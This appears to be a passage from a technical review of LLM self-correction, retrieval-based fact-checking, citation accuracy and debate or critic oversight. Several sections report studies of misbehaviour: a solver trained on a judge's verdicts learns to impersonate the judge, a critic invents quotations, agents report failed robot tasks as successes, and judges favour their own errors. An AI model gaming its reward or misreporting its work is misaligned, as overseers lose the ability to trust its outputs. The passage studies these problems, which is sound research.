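In 2023, Huang and colleagues gave an early warning about unaided review in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 GSM8K problems, but after reviewing its answers it had only 183 right. Since only nine answers were wrong at first, Reitich calculates that the review broke between 8 and 17 right ones. When Huang and colleagues used the known solutions so that the model revised only wrong answers, the score rose to 195. The unaided test was harsh, and even a careful reviewer could fail it, because at 95.5% accuracy review raises the score only if the share of wrong answers it fixes (f) is more than 21 times the share of right answers it breaks (b).

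Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed earlier work in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no convincing success on general tasks when the only feedback came from prompting a model. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training in correction, or on unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers divide into parts that can be checked separately.

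Models may have trouble correcting an error partly because it is their own. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports a finding by Tsui that models often correct an error when it appears to come from a user or tool, but miss the identical error in their own output. Fourteen open models missed 64.5% of such errors on average. Adding the word "Wait" after the output reduced this rate by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed to correct the errors.

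More recent tests have found tasks where unaided review does help. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without tools and found the largest gains on satisfiability problems, in which the model has to find true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and on average the review removed 66% of each model's errors.

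When the same model reviewed answers to a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, it changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. In a word game with no single right move, the model changed its clue in about 99% of turns and did worse.

These results fit the exception the 2024 survey made for suitable tasks. They may matter less in practice, because when a model can easily check its own answer, a short program can usually check it too. Stav and colleagues also did not compare review with the same number of fresh attempts, so some of the gain may come from the second try.

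Models trained to reason at length seem to gain less from review, perhaps because they already check their work before answering. In the same study, Gemini 3 Pro improved only from 80.9% to 82.3% on hard open-ended questions. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* that most of DeepSeek-V3's scores barely moved under any of the correction methods they tried. One exception was QwQ, a smaller reasoning model that improved on most of their question sets.

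Tie and colleagues also show that access to a tool does not guarantee improvement. Reflexion, which has the model reflect in writing on a failed attempt before retrying, lost 18.8 points on GSM8K without tools and gained 3.4 with them. But Self-Refine, which uses no tools, gained 5.3 points on the same problems, and the tool-based method of Gou and colleagues lost 9.0. The outside resources in this comparison included search engines and knowledge bases, which help little with arithmetic.

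Each question set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little. Self-Refine's biggest gain, 22 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is also suspect. The average starting score was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among GPQA's usual four options. Some first answers may have been marked wrong for reasons such as formatting, which a second pass could fix without better reasoning.

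DeVilling's Mirror Loop study had three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, revise their outputs ten times on tasks in arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. Half of the 144 sequences included one outside check, such as a calculation, at the third round. The study used normalized edit distance to measure how much of the text changed between successive versions. In the sequences without a check, this distance fell from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in the later ones. In the sequences with a check, it rose by 28% just afterwards.

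But edit distance measures changes in wording, not accuracy. A model that has found the right answer should stop rewriting it, so a falling edit distance could mean success. The rise after the check is also hard to interpret, since adding almost any new text to the context might cause more rewriting. DeVilling states that accuracy in arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly without the check, but gives no figures. The study is reasonable evidence that small models settle into rewording their work, but weak evidence that a single check improves it.

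### A failing test compared with another attempt

If an agent reads a failed test, rewrites the program and passes, the test output may have helped, or the agent may just have needed another try. Models generate text partly at random, so a new attempt at the same prompt can succeed even without the test output.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated these explanations with a placebo, as in a drug trial. Three small coding models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, attempted 378 short Python tasks. After a failure, they had up to eight retries under one of four conditions. The table shows the percentage of tasks they solved:

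| What the model saw before each retry | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Only the original task | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Its failed program and a bare notice of failure | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

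The smallest model scored 12.2 points higher when given the test output than with no retry, and 18.3 points higher with fresh attempts. The test output had no significant advantage over the bare notice at any model size. For the largest model, the differences between fresh attempts and the other conditions could be due to chance.

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring. A model that saw its failed program produced a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. Including solutions to other tasks in the prompt did no measurable harm, so prompt length alone doesn't explain the result. The harm was larger for models with worse first attempts and almost disappeared for the model with the best. This suggests that much stronger models may not be affected, although six configurations are too few to establish a general rule.

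All four conditions still relied on the test to decide when to stop, and a task counted as solved once any attempt passed. This resembles Park and Choi's pilot, where most of the benefit seemed to come from rejecting bad changes. Without a test, someone has to choose among the attempts, and models do this poorly. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer in eight attempts on 54.7% of competition mathematics problems, but picked a right answer on only 41.9%.

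İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found more value in the content of test results. The experiment used even smaller models and covered 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. A program had to pass both visible and hidden tests to count as a success. Fresh attempts solved 26 cases, while showing the model only its failed code solved 8. Adding facts from the test run to the failed code raised the total to 26, which was 15 more than adding generic text in the same format. The facts therefore seem to have offset the harm of showing the failed code, but the result was no better than starting fresh. Even this finding needs caution, because generic text did better than the facts in a small separate sample.

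Both studies used small models on short, self-contained programs. Outside evidence should help more when it contains something the model could not have guessed, because trying again can't reliably supply a fact the model never learned. On factual questions, Gou and colleagues let each model make several fresh attempts and kept the one closest to the reference answer. Revising the wrong answers with search results still scored 4.5 points higher for one model and 3.3 for the other.

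Build logs also describe a particular machine and its software. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026) tested whether models could repair software that no longer built after a move to a different type of processor. When given the logs from each failed build, most models repaired substantially more of the software over successive rounds, though extra attempts alone would have produced some of that gain.

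### Choosing the tool, the feedback and the stopping point

The tool should provide evidence about whatever the model is most likely to have wrong. The refund program needs a test with a known total, since an interpreter would run a program with the wrong tax rule without reporting an error. If the mistake is in the tax rule itself, the agent needs the text of the rule.

More detailed feedback is not always better. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) compared several kinds of feedback and found that test results led to the most repairs overall and human feedback to the fewest. Simply telling the model that its code had failed worked nearly as well as giving it test results, and slightly better on one of the two benchmarks. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2025) found that hints about an error's location made all three models tested worse at correcting it.

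A designer can reasonably start by returning the failing input, the expected value and the actual value. With a small model, the designer should also try discarding the failed program and starting again, which used the fewest tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes) in all of Verma's comparisons. If the feedback includes expected values, the agent could copy those values into the program, so the designer should use other tests to decide whether to accept the patch, as in İşcan's experiment.

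Work that already passes its tests should not go back to the model for revision. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material from another model, the revising model broke 100.

Where an outside check exists, it should also determine when the model stops revising. If the model instead stops when its answer no longer changes, that answer may still be wrong. Liu and Meng tried stopping based on the model's own confidence, which prevented harmful revisions, but asking the model for its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

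Researchers have not agreed on how many rounds to allow. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) describes one repair tool that allows three turns and another that allows ten. Gou and colleagues got most of their gains in two or three rounds, and the first two checks in *BiVerify* accounted for 84.6% of its improvement. Verma advises against going much beyond two retries, but the first two produced only about half of the possible gain, and returns did not approach zero until the seventh. Later retries are probably worthwhile if each takes a few seconds and a mistake, such as a wrong invoice, would anger a customer.

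After a failed check, the model can revise its answer again, but *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists two other options, generating a new attempt or going back to an earlier step. The shop's agent could try one or two revisions and then start again from the original task. It should save every version with its test results, because later rounds can undo a repair. In *BiVerify*, 27 answers became right at some point but were wrong at the end. If no version passes within the limit, the agent should hand the job to a person, along with the tests that still fail.

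## Checking claims against retrieved sources

Tests can show whether the shop's billing program computes the right total, but not how long a refund takes to reach a customer's card or what the tax authority requires. The evidence for such claims is in documents, so a system has to find the right document, compare it with the claim and change the answer if the two conflict.

### The procedure, with five claims

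Suppose a customer asks how returns work, and the shop's agent drafts this answer: "You can return any item within 30 days. We refund the sales tax as well as the price. The money reaches your card in three to five working days. Return postage is free. Most online shops charge for it." The check has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that could each be true or false on their own, and leave out sentences that assert nothing. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, has a model judge decide which sentences need a citation. Concrete facts, numbers, comparisons and attributions do, while introductions and summaries of already cited claims don't.
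2. Write a query for each claim, without including the claimed answer.
3. Retrieve a passage, preferably from whoever decides or records the fact.
4. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is silent.
5. Keep, revise or withdraw the claim. A revised claim is new text, so it goes through the check again.

With invented sources, the check might go like this:

| Claim | Query | Evidence | Verdict | Action |
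|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns within 30 days | Time limit for returns | Shop's returns policy: 30 days | Supports | Keep |
| Refund includes sales tax | Sales tax on refunded orders | Tax authority's guidance: seller must refund it | Supports | Keep |
| Money arrives in 3 to 5 working days | Time for a refund to reach a card | Payment company's documentation: 5 to 10 working days | Contradicts | Revise |
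| Return postage is free | Who pays return postage | Shop's returns policy: the shop pays | Supports | Keep |
| Most online shops charge for returns | Share of online shops that charge for returns | Nothing relevant found | Silent | Withdraw |

The supported share is 3/5, or 60%. After the revision and the withdrawal, it is 4/4, or 100%. The agent could also have reached 100% by deleting both failed claims, but then the customer wouldn't learn when her money will arrive. A designer who tracks the supported share should also check that the response still answers the question.

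Support is also different from truth. The withdrawn claim about other shops could be correct, and the returns policy could be out of date.

### Retrieval before the answer and after it

Many systems retrieve documents before the model writes, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This can supply facts the model never learned, such as a particular shop's returns policy. It does not catch mistakes the model makes while writing, such as miscopying a number or adding a claim that none of the documents contain.

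Retrieval after the draft can catch those mistakes, but it mostly misses omissions. If the draft doesn't mention that customers can't return sale items, there is no claim to check. The queries also come from the draft, so an error in the draft can influence the search meant to find it. Neither kind of retrieval catches an error in the source.

*AREX* (2026), a research agent from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, combines the two. It relies on the idea that checking a candidate answer against each of several conditions is much easier than finding an answer that meets them all. For the shop, finding a courier that serves a remote island, accepts batteries and charges under $10 could take a long search, but checking one courier takes three lookups.

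The agent searches, then produces an answer with its evidence and a confidence score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise it either keeps the useful findings and investigates the unresolved conditions, or discards everything and starts again. If no answer reaches the threshold within the allowed rounds, the system returns the one with the highest score. The score draws on the documents, but the final decision still depends on the agent's evaluation of its own answer. A stricter check would require a passage for every condition and have a separate evaluator compare each passage with its condition.

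### How often citations support their claims

A citation looks like the result of such a check, but a model can add one without having checked anything. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, measured this with two tables. In one, C_ij is 1 if statement i cites source j. In the other, S_ij is 1 if source j actually supports statement i. Then:

citation accuracy = Σ C_ij S_ij / Σ C_ij

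citation thoroughness = Σ C_ij S_ij / Σ S_ij

In one worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are right, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The listed sources support its statements in ten places, and the answer correctly cites four of these, so its thoroughness is 4/10. Only one of the six relevant statements has no support in any listed source, so some of the wrong citations are attached to statements that another listed source supports.

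One study tested nine public search and research systems on 303 questions in August 2025. Citation accuracy ranged from 31.4% for GPT-5 with web search to 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. A model judge, GPT-5 by default, decided whether sources supported statements, and its verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with human labels on 100 cases. Some figures are also hard to reconcile. Perplexity's research mode had a citation accuracy of 58.0%, yet 97.5% of its relevant statements supposedly had no support in any listed source.

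Other tests produced quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites accuracies of 78% to 94% on a 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks, and a best score of 65% for citation quality on a 2026 benchmark drawn from real Perplexity use. It also separates citations to sources that don't exist from citations to real sources that don't support the claim. More citations did not mean more accurate ones in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), the benchmark behind the 78% to 94% figures, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's research mode averaged 111 effective citations per report but was less accurate than Perplexity's.

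*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. A program paired sentences with their citations and fetched the linked pages, and a model judged whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the specific facts. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. But the share of cases in which the page supported the facts ranged from only 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that a claim is correct.

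The method may make the models look worse than they are. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence, including some it may not have been intended to cover. The judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, and if the fact-checking judge had the same limit, it would have missed facts further down. Because of these choices, and because the questions and models differed, we can't safely conclude from the lower numbers that citations got worse between 2025 and 2026.

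Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models. The table shows the percentage of citations that supported their facts:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The average fall is 42 percentage points, but most of GPT-5.4's fall comes below 10 calls and above 100. Between 10 and 100 calls, it lost 8.7 points and Opus 4.6 lost 15.7. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. Agents that search more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

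Some errors arise when one part of a system summarises the work of another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced mistakes through three open-source research systems on 20 tasks. Components that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a component that summarised all the results of a search at once made mistakes in 62.0%. These mistakes included missing and incomplete citations as well as invented claims.

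In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the main agent. About 31% of those were claims its input didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues told the main agent not to use uncited information and gave it snippets from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised the share of claims with supporting citations by 5%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the automatic labels matched human ones on only 76% of 50 sentences, but the fix still makes sense because checking a claim against an agent's notes can't reveal an error in the notes.

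### Queries that presuppose the answer

If the agent searches for "refund arrives in three to five working days", it will tend to find pages that contain those words, perhaps about a different payment company. Searching for "How long does a refund take to reach a card?" is more likely to find the correct figure. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) gives similar pairs, such as "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" and "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" *Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes this bias in choosing which evidence to look at from bias in interpreting evidence already there.

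Xiao and Yu (2026) measured both in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events so models couldn't answer from memory. Each collection contained balanced sets of documents for a right and a wrong answer. The agent could make eight calls to search or open documents. In one condition, a user suggested the wrong answer beforehand, and in the other, nobody suggested an answer. The table shows the six models that the suggestion clearly harmed. All columns except the last give falls in percentage points.

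| Model | Accuracy | Found opposing evidence | Opened it | Followed the suggestion after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |

The two GPT-5.6 models failed mostly because their searches did not find the opposing documents. Qwen3-Next usually found them but often didn't open them. The other three affected models opened them about as often as before, or only somewhat less, and still gave more wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable harm.

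The search tool matched keywords, so repeating the suggested name in a query was enough to favour documents that supported it. A search engine that matches meaning might reduce this effect. The models may also have treated the user's suggestion as reliable or been inclined to agree with it. When a model produced its own hypothesis, which is closer to an agent checking its own draft, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a loaded query can keep a model from finding the truth than that agents usually mislead themselves this way.

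Telling models to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next. But MiniMax M2.5's accuracy fell by another 10.5 points, even though it opened opposing documents more often. A designer should test such an instruction on the model that will use it. Running two queries for each claim, one neutral and one for the opposite claim, would avoid relying on the model to search for opposing evidence.

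Deep research modes don't reliably correct for a loaded question either. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked debate questions such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Between 54.7% and 94.8% of the answers from these modes left out one of the two sides entirely. A question worded this way tends to get a one-sided answer from anyone, which is a good reason to avoid such wording in a fact-checking query.

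### Sources that repeat the model's own belief

Suppose the shop publishes the agent's draft before anyone checks it. A month later, the agent searches for how long refunds take, finds the help page, and treats "three to five working days" as confirmed. The page only repeats the model's own earlier claim, so it isn't outside evidence.

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this on a larger scale with 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In each round, a model answered a question ten times from a set of web pages, then expanded one or more of its answers into articles that joined or replaced the original pages. Druck and Smith called a question collapsed when all ten answers named the same things or, for questions whose answers were not lists, when every pair of answers they compared were paraphrases of each other. By the end, 79.6% of the 1,528 simulations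 had collapsed, while control runs without self-written articles did not.

In the version that replaced one page per round, the share of collapsed questions among those comparing products, people or places rose from 3% at the start to 22.8% after a single article replaced a page. Replacing every page at once raised the share only to 28.7%. The models cited their own articles more often than the number of those articles would predict, even after Druck and Smith controlled for quality.

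Collapse means that the answers became the same, whether or not they were true. Most questions were like "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", which has no correct answer. Nine runs of that question ended with different lists of streamers, so the agreement within each run depended on which answers happened to become articles. The simulations added no new human writing, which probably made collapse more common than it would be on the real web.

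A system can avoid checking claims against its own writing by recording everything it publishes or saves, including its notes, and excluding those pages when it checks a claim. But it can't easily recognise articles that other people wrote with the same model.

### When the model and the source disagree

Even after a good search, the model has to resolve any conflict between a source and its own answer. Retrieval is useless if the model always keeps its original answer, but a model that always defers to sources will repeat their errors.

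Models make both mistakes. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark, ClashEval, in which models replaced correct knowledge with incorrect retrieved content more than 60% of the time. Xiao and Yu cite another 2024 study, by Xie and colleagues, which found that models accept coherent outside evidence but tend to favour evidence that matches their memory. The last column of the table above shows a related failure. In 45% of the trials where MiniMax M2.5 opened a document supporting the right answer, it still followed the user's wrong suggestion. The facts were fictional, so the model was following the suggestion rather than something it had learned in training.

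The order of search results also matters. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, placing a document that supported the wrong answer first, ahead of one that supported the right answer, increased wrong answers by 7.6 to 66.0 points in nine models. The effect almost disappeared when the models received all the evidence at once. They may have done better because they no longer had to choose what to open, or because they could count how many documents supported each answer. In the published example, three documents supported the right answer and two supported the wrong one. An agent that had to search could make only three calls, enough to search once and open one document on each side, so it had little basis for choosing between the answers.

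Deliberately false pages may be easier to resist than these results suggest. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, added articles in which a model had replaced correct names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. When these articles were two-thirds of the pool, they made up 19% of a standard keyword ranker's top ten results. Only 0.5% of the answering model's citations were to them, and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. But each question also had ten ordinary pages in the pool, while an obscure question might have only one page, which might be wrong.

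For the shop, the best rule is to prefer information from whoever controls the fact. The agent should trust the payment company's current documentation over the model's memory or a blog post about refunds. If two authoritative sources conflict, the agent should report the conflict and the date of each source, rather than choose the figure that matches its draft.

### Agreement among model-written sources

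Agreement among several pages is stronger evidence than one page if the pages make mistakes independently. If each of three pages has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If one model wrote all three and makes the same mistakes in each, the chance is still 20%.

Model-written pages are already common among the sources that models cite. Druck and Smith ran a detector on the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions and classed 38.9% as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Detectors make mistakes, and these percentages include pages labelled "mixed". Most of the questions were about the best products, people and places, which attract a lot of marketing, so the share could be much lower for questions about tax rules.

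Yu and colleagues showed why ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the problem. For each of 1,000 questions, they took ten web pages and gradually added 20 articles that a model had written by combining those pages. The articles eventually made up 67% of the pool and about 80% of the top ten results, but answer accuracy stayed between 68% and 71%. The articles were correct more often than the original pages (66.8% against 51.7%), presumably because each combined several pages. Model-written sources are therefore not necessarily worse, but ten results may now contain only as much evidence as two or three did before.

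*When the Miner is the Generator* (Chen and Li, 2026) proposes sorting data into raw observations, material that a model has changed but that can still be traced to observations, and material that a model wrote entirely. The paper reports no experiments, and tracing material is hard on the web, where few articles describe how their authors worked. But the sorting is useful for checking important claims. An agent can follow each page's references back to a measurement, law, contract or first-hand account, and count those origins instead of pages. Five articles that lead to the same survey are one piece of evidence. An article that can't be traced to any such origin may still suggest what to search for, but it shouldn't count as confirmation.

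### Questions that no source can settle

Some claims fail the check because no document could prove or disprove them. Whether the shop's 30-day limit is fair to customers is partly a judgement about what shops owe people. The agent should separately check sources for what the law requires, what competitors offer and what customers complain about. For the judgement, it should describe the main positions and the reasons behind them. If the customer wants a recommendation, the agent can give one, but it should say which value the recommendation depends on.

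Other facts have not been recorded yet. No page can establish whether the new refund rule will reduce complaints next month, and a refund that the bank processed a minute ago may not appear in any system the agent can read. The agent should give the date of its latest evidence, say which record would settle the question and when that record should exist, and label any estimate as an estimate. For example, it should say "I found no record of your refund as of this morning" rather than "you have not been refunded", which may be false.

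Sometimes there is no record to check a claim against, because it was lost or never made. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* includes the question of where fortune cookies originated, with the reference answer that the precise origin is unclear. A system that must label every claim true or false can't give that answer.

Models differ greatly in how often they leave a question open. In Xiao and Yu's experiment with conflicting documents, GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of trials and Claude Opus 5 in only 3%. With one document on each side and no way to rank them, declining was often the better answer if the agent also reported the claim in each document.

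## Using a second model as reviewer or opponent

When no test or document settles a question, a designer can have a second model review the agent's work. That model usually receives only what the agent wrote, so its review helps only if it has information the agent lacked or detects something the agent missed.

### Critics, judges and debates

A critic reads the task and the patch, then gives a list of the problems it finds to the agent or a person, who decides what to change. A judge reads the same material, often with a list of criteria called a rubric, and returns a score, a choice between two patches, or a decision to accept or reject. In a debate, one model defends an answer while another attacks it or defends a different one. After a fixed number of turns, a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which side is right. Experiments often compare debate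 with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed.

A critic might write that the refund patch returns the discount twice when a discounted order is partly refunded. The agent can check this by running such an order. A judge might instead give the patch a score of 7 out of 10, which gives the agent almost no idea what to change. In a debate, the agent could reply that the discount applies only once, and the judge would have to work out the order's total to know which side to believe.

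None of this adds an observation of the shop. A different model adds whatever it learned in training that the agent's model did not. A copy of the same model lacks even that, but *VeriHarness* (2026) gives four reasons it can still help. Several attempts at one task reveal disagreements that a single attempt would not. A reviewer can concentrate on one claim at a time. It can use a tool to check something that the generator, with the same tools, never looked up. People can also give it a checklist based on earlier failures. The first two make better use of what the model already has, and the last two bring in outside evidence. These advantages may explain why, in Bai and colleagues' robot tests, a fresh copy of Codex's model recognised most of the failures that the agent had reported as successes.

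### Why debate might favour the truth

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to supervise AI systems. Its central premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If the agent falsely claims that its patch computes every refund correctly, it has to keep its whole account consistent with the code, while its opponent needs to find only one order with a wrong refund total. The judge can check that order without understanding the program. If opponents reliably find such orders, making true claims becomes the easiest way to win.

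Debate exposes a flaw only if the opponent can identify it. If both debaters come from one model that has learned the wrong tax rule, neither will question it. The judge will read a lively argument about discounts and may become more confident in the wrong total. The judge also has to recognise a valid refutation, because a debater can attack a true claim with a bad argument. How often both conditions hold is an empirical question.

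### Debate experiments since 2024

In the experiments that favoured debate most clearly, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a long text that the judge could not read, and debate beat consultancy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything, and found smaller gains. Debaters who can quote a hidden text give the judge evidence, so part of the first result probably came from retrieval rather than argument. According to Google DeepMind's overview *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers in a third 2024 project trained models by having them debate themselves, which raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

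Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids. Neither kind of task involved hidden information. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic built on the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

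| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

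In the last two pairs, the judge checked less once a critic appeared, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The critics in those pairs were also no better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Because both problems occurred together, we can't tell from five pairs which matters more. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, although the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. Further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing. In those three pairs, verdicts after a single critique matched verdicts after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time, so a single critique seems preferable to a full debate.

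Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known technologies, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

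This result is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing again would have moved it back towards 50%. The percentages also correspond to about 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy, and with groups of that size, the final difference of 9 points could easily be chance.

Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (narrowly missing statistical significance), and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already knew most of the answers. By the break-even rule for a round of review, a judge that starts at 85% gains only if debate corrects its wrong answers at nearly six times the rate at which it makes right answers wrong. In other runs, Carro and colleagues instructed the model judges to hold a false belief, and most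 of them kept it. These judges may have been following the instruction rather than resisting the arguments, so the title's contrast between humans and models seems too strong.

### Debate during training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a judge's verdicts as the training reward. One model played both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker judge, kept fixed during training, voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

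Without a critic, rewards kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less accurate. For example, the solver learned to add text that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

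The solver and critic shared all their weights, so criticism can clearly be useful even when both models have the same training. A critic with the same gaps in its mathematics as the solver can still detect a fake verdict in a solution. Shared gaps might account for some of the remaining difference, but Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy stopped improving.

The critic also learned bad habits. With no word limit, it won almost every exchange by writing long critiques that persuaded the judge. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solutions it was attacking. Telling it to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because the reward favoured attack. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. However, the word limits they used also prevented the critic from explaining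 subtle errors.

### Judges that favour their own work

A judge may give its own model's answers high scores because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tests for bias by comparing the judge's score with a trusted assessment of the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a panel of other models as the comparison. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the panel did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. The judges favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges seem to be responding to the answers themselves.

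The size of the bias varies greatly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small Gemma model overestimated itself by nearly 11 points on a medical benchmark. The bias was lower for criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed instructions. In *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% too low to 90% too high relative to other judges. A designer therefore has to measure the particular judge's bias instead of applying a standard correction.

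A more important question is whether a model acting as judge accepts its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images, using only wrong answers and hiding which model had written them. Even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models.

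Comparisons of self-review with outside review can mislead if they don't account for how hard the errors are to catch. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions to hard mathematics problems than in other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also had the most difficulty catching Gemini's errors, so they may have been more subtle.

Where the work appears in the conversation can also affect the verdict. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten frontier models and found that they often rated an action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when it came from elsewhere. The effect was strongest for actions they had just generated and mostly disappeared for actions by people or other models. A designer who tests a reviewer only on other models' work could therefore miss this bias.

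### Errors that reviewers share

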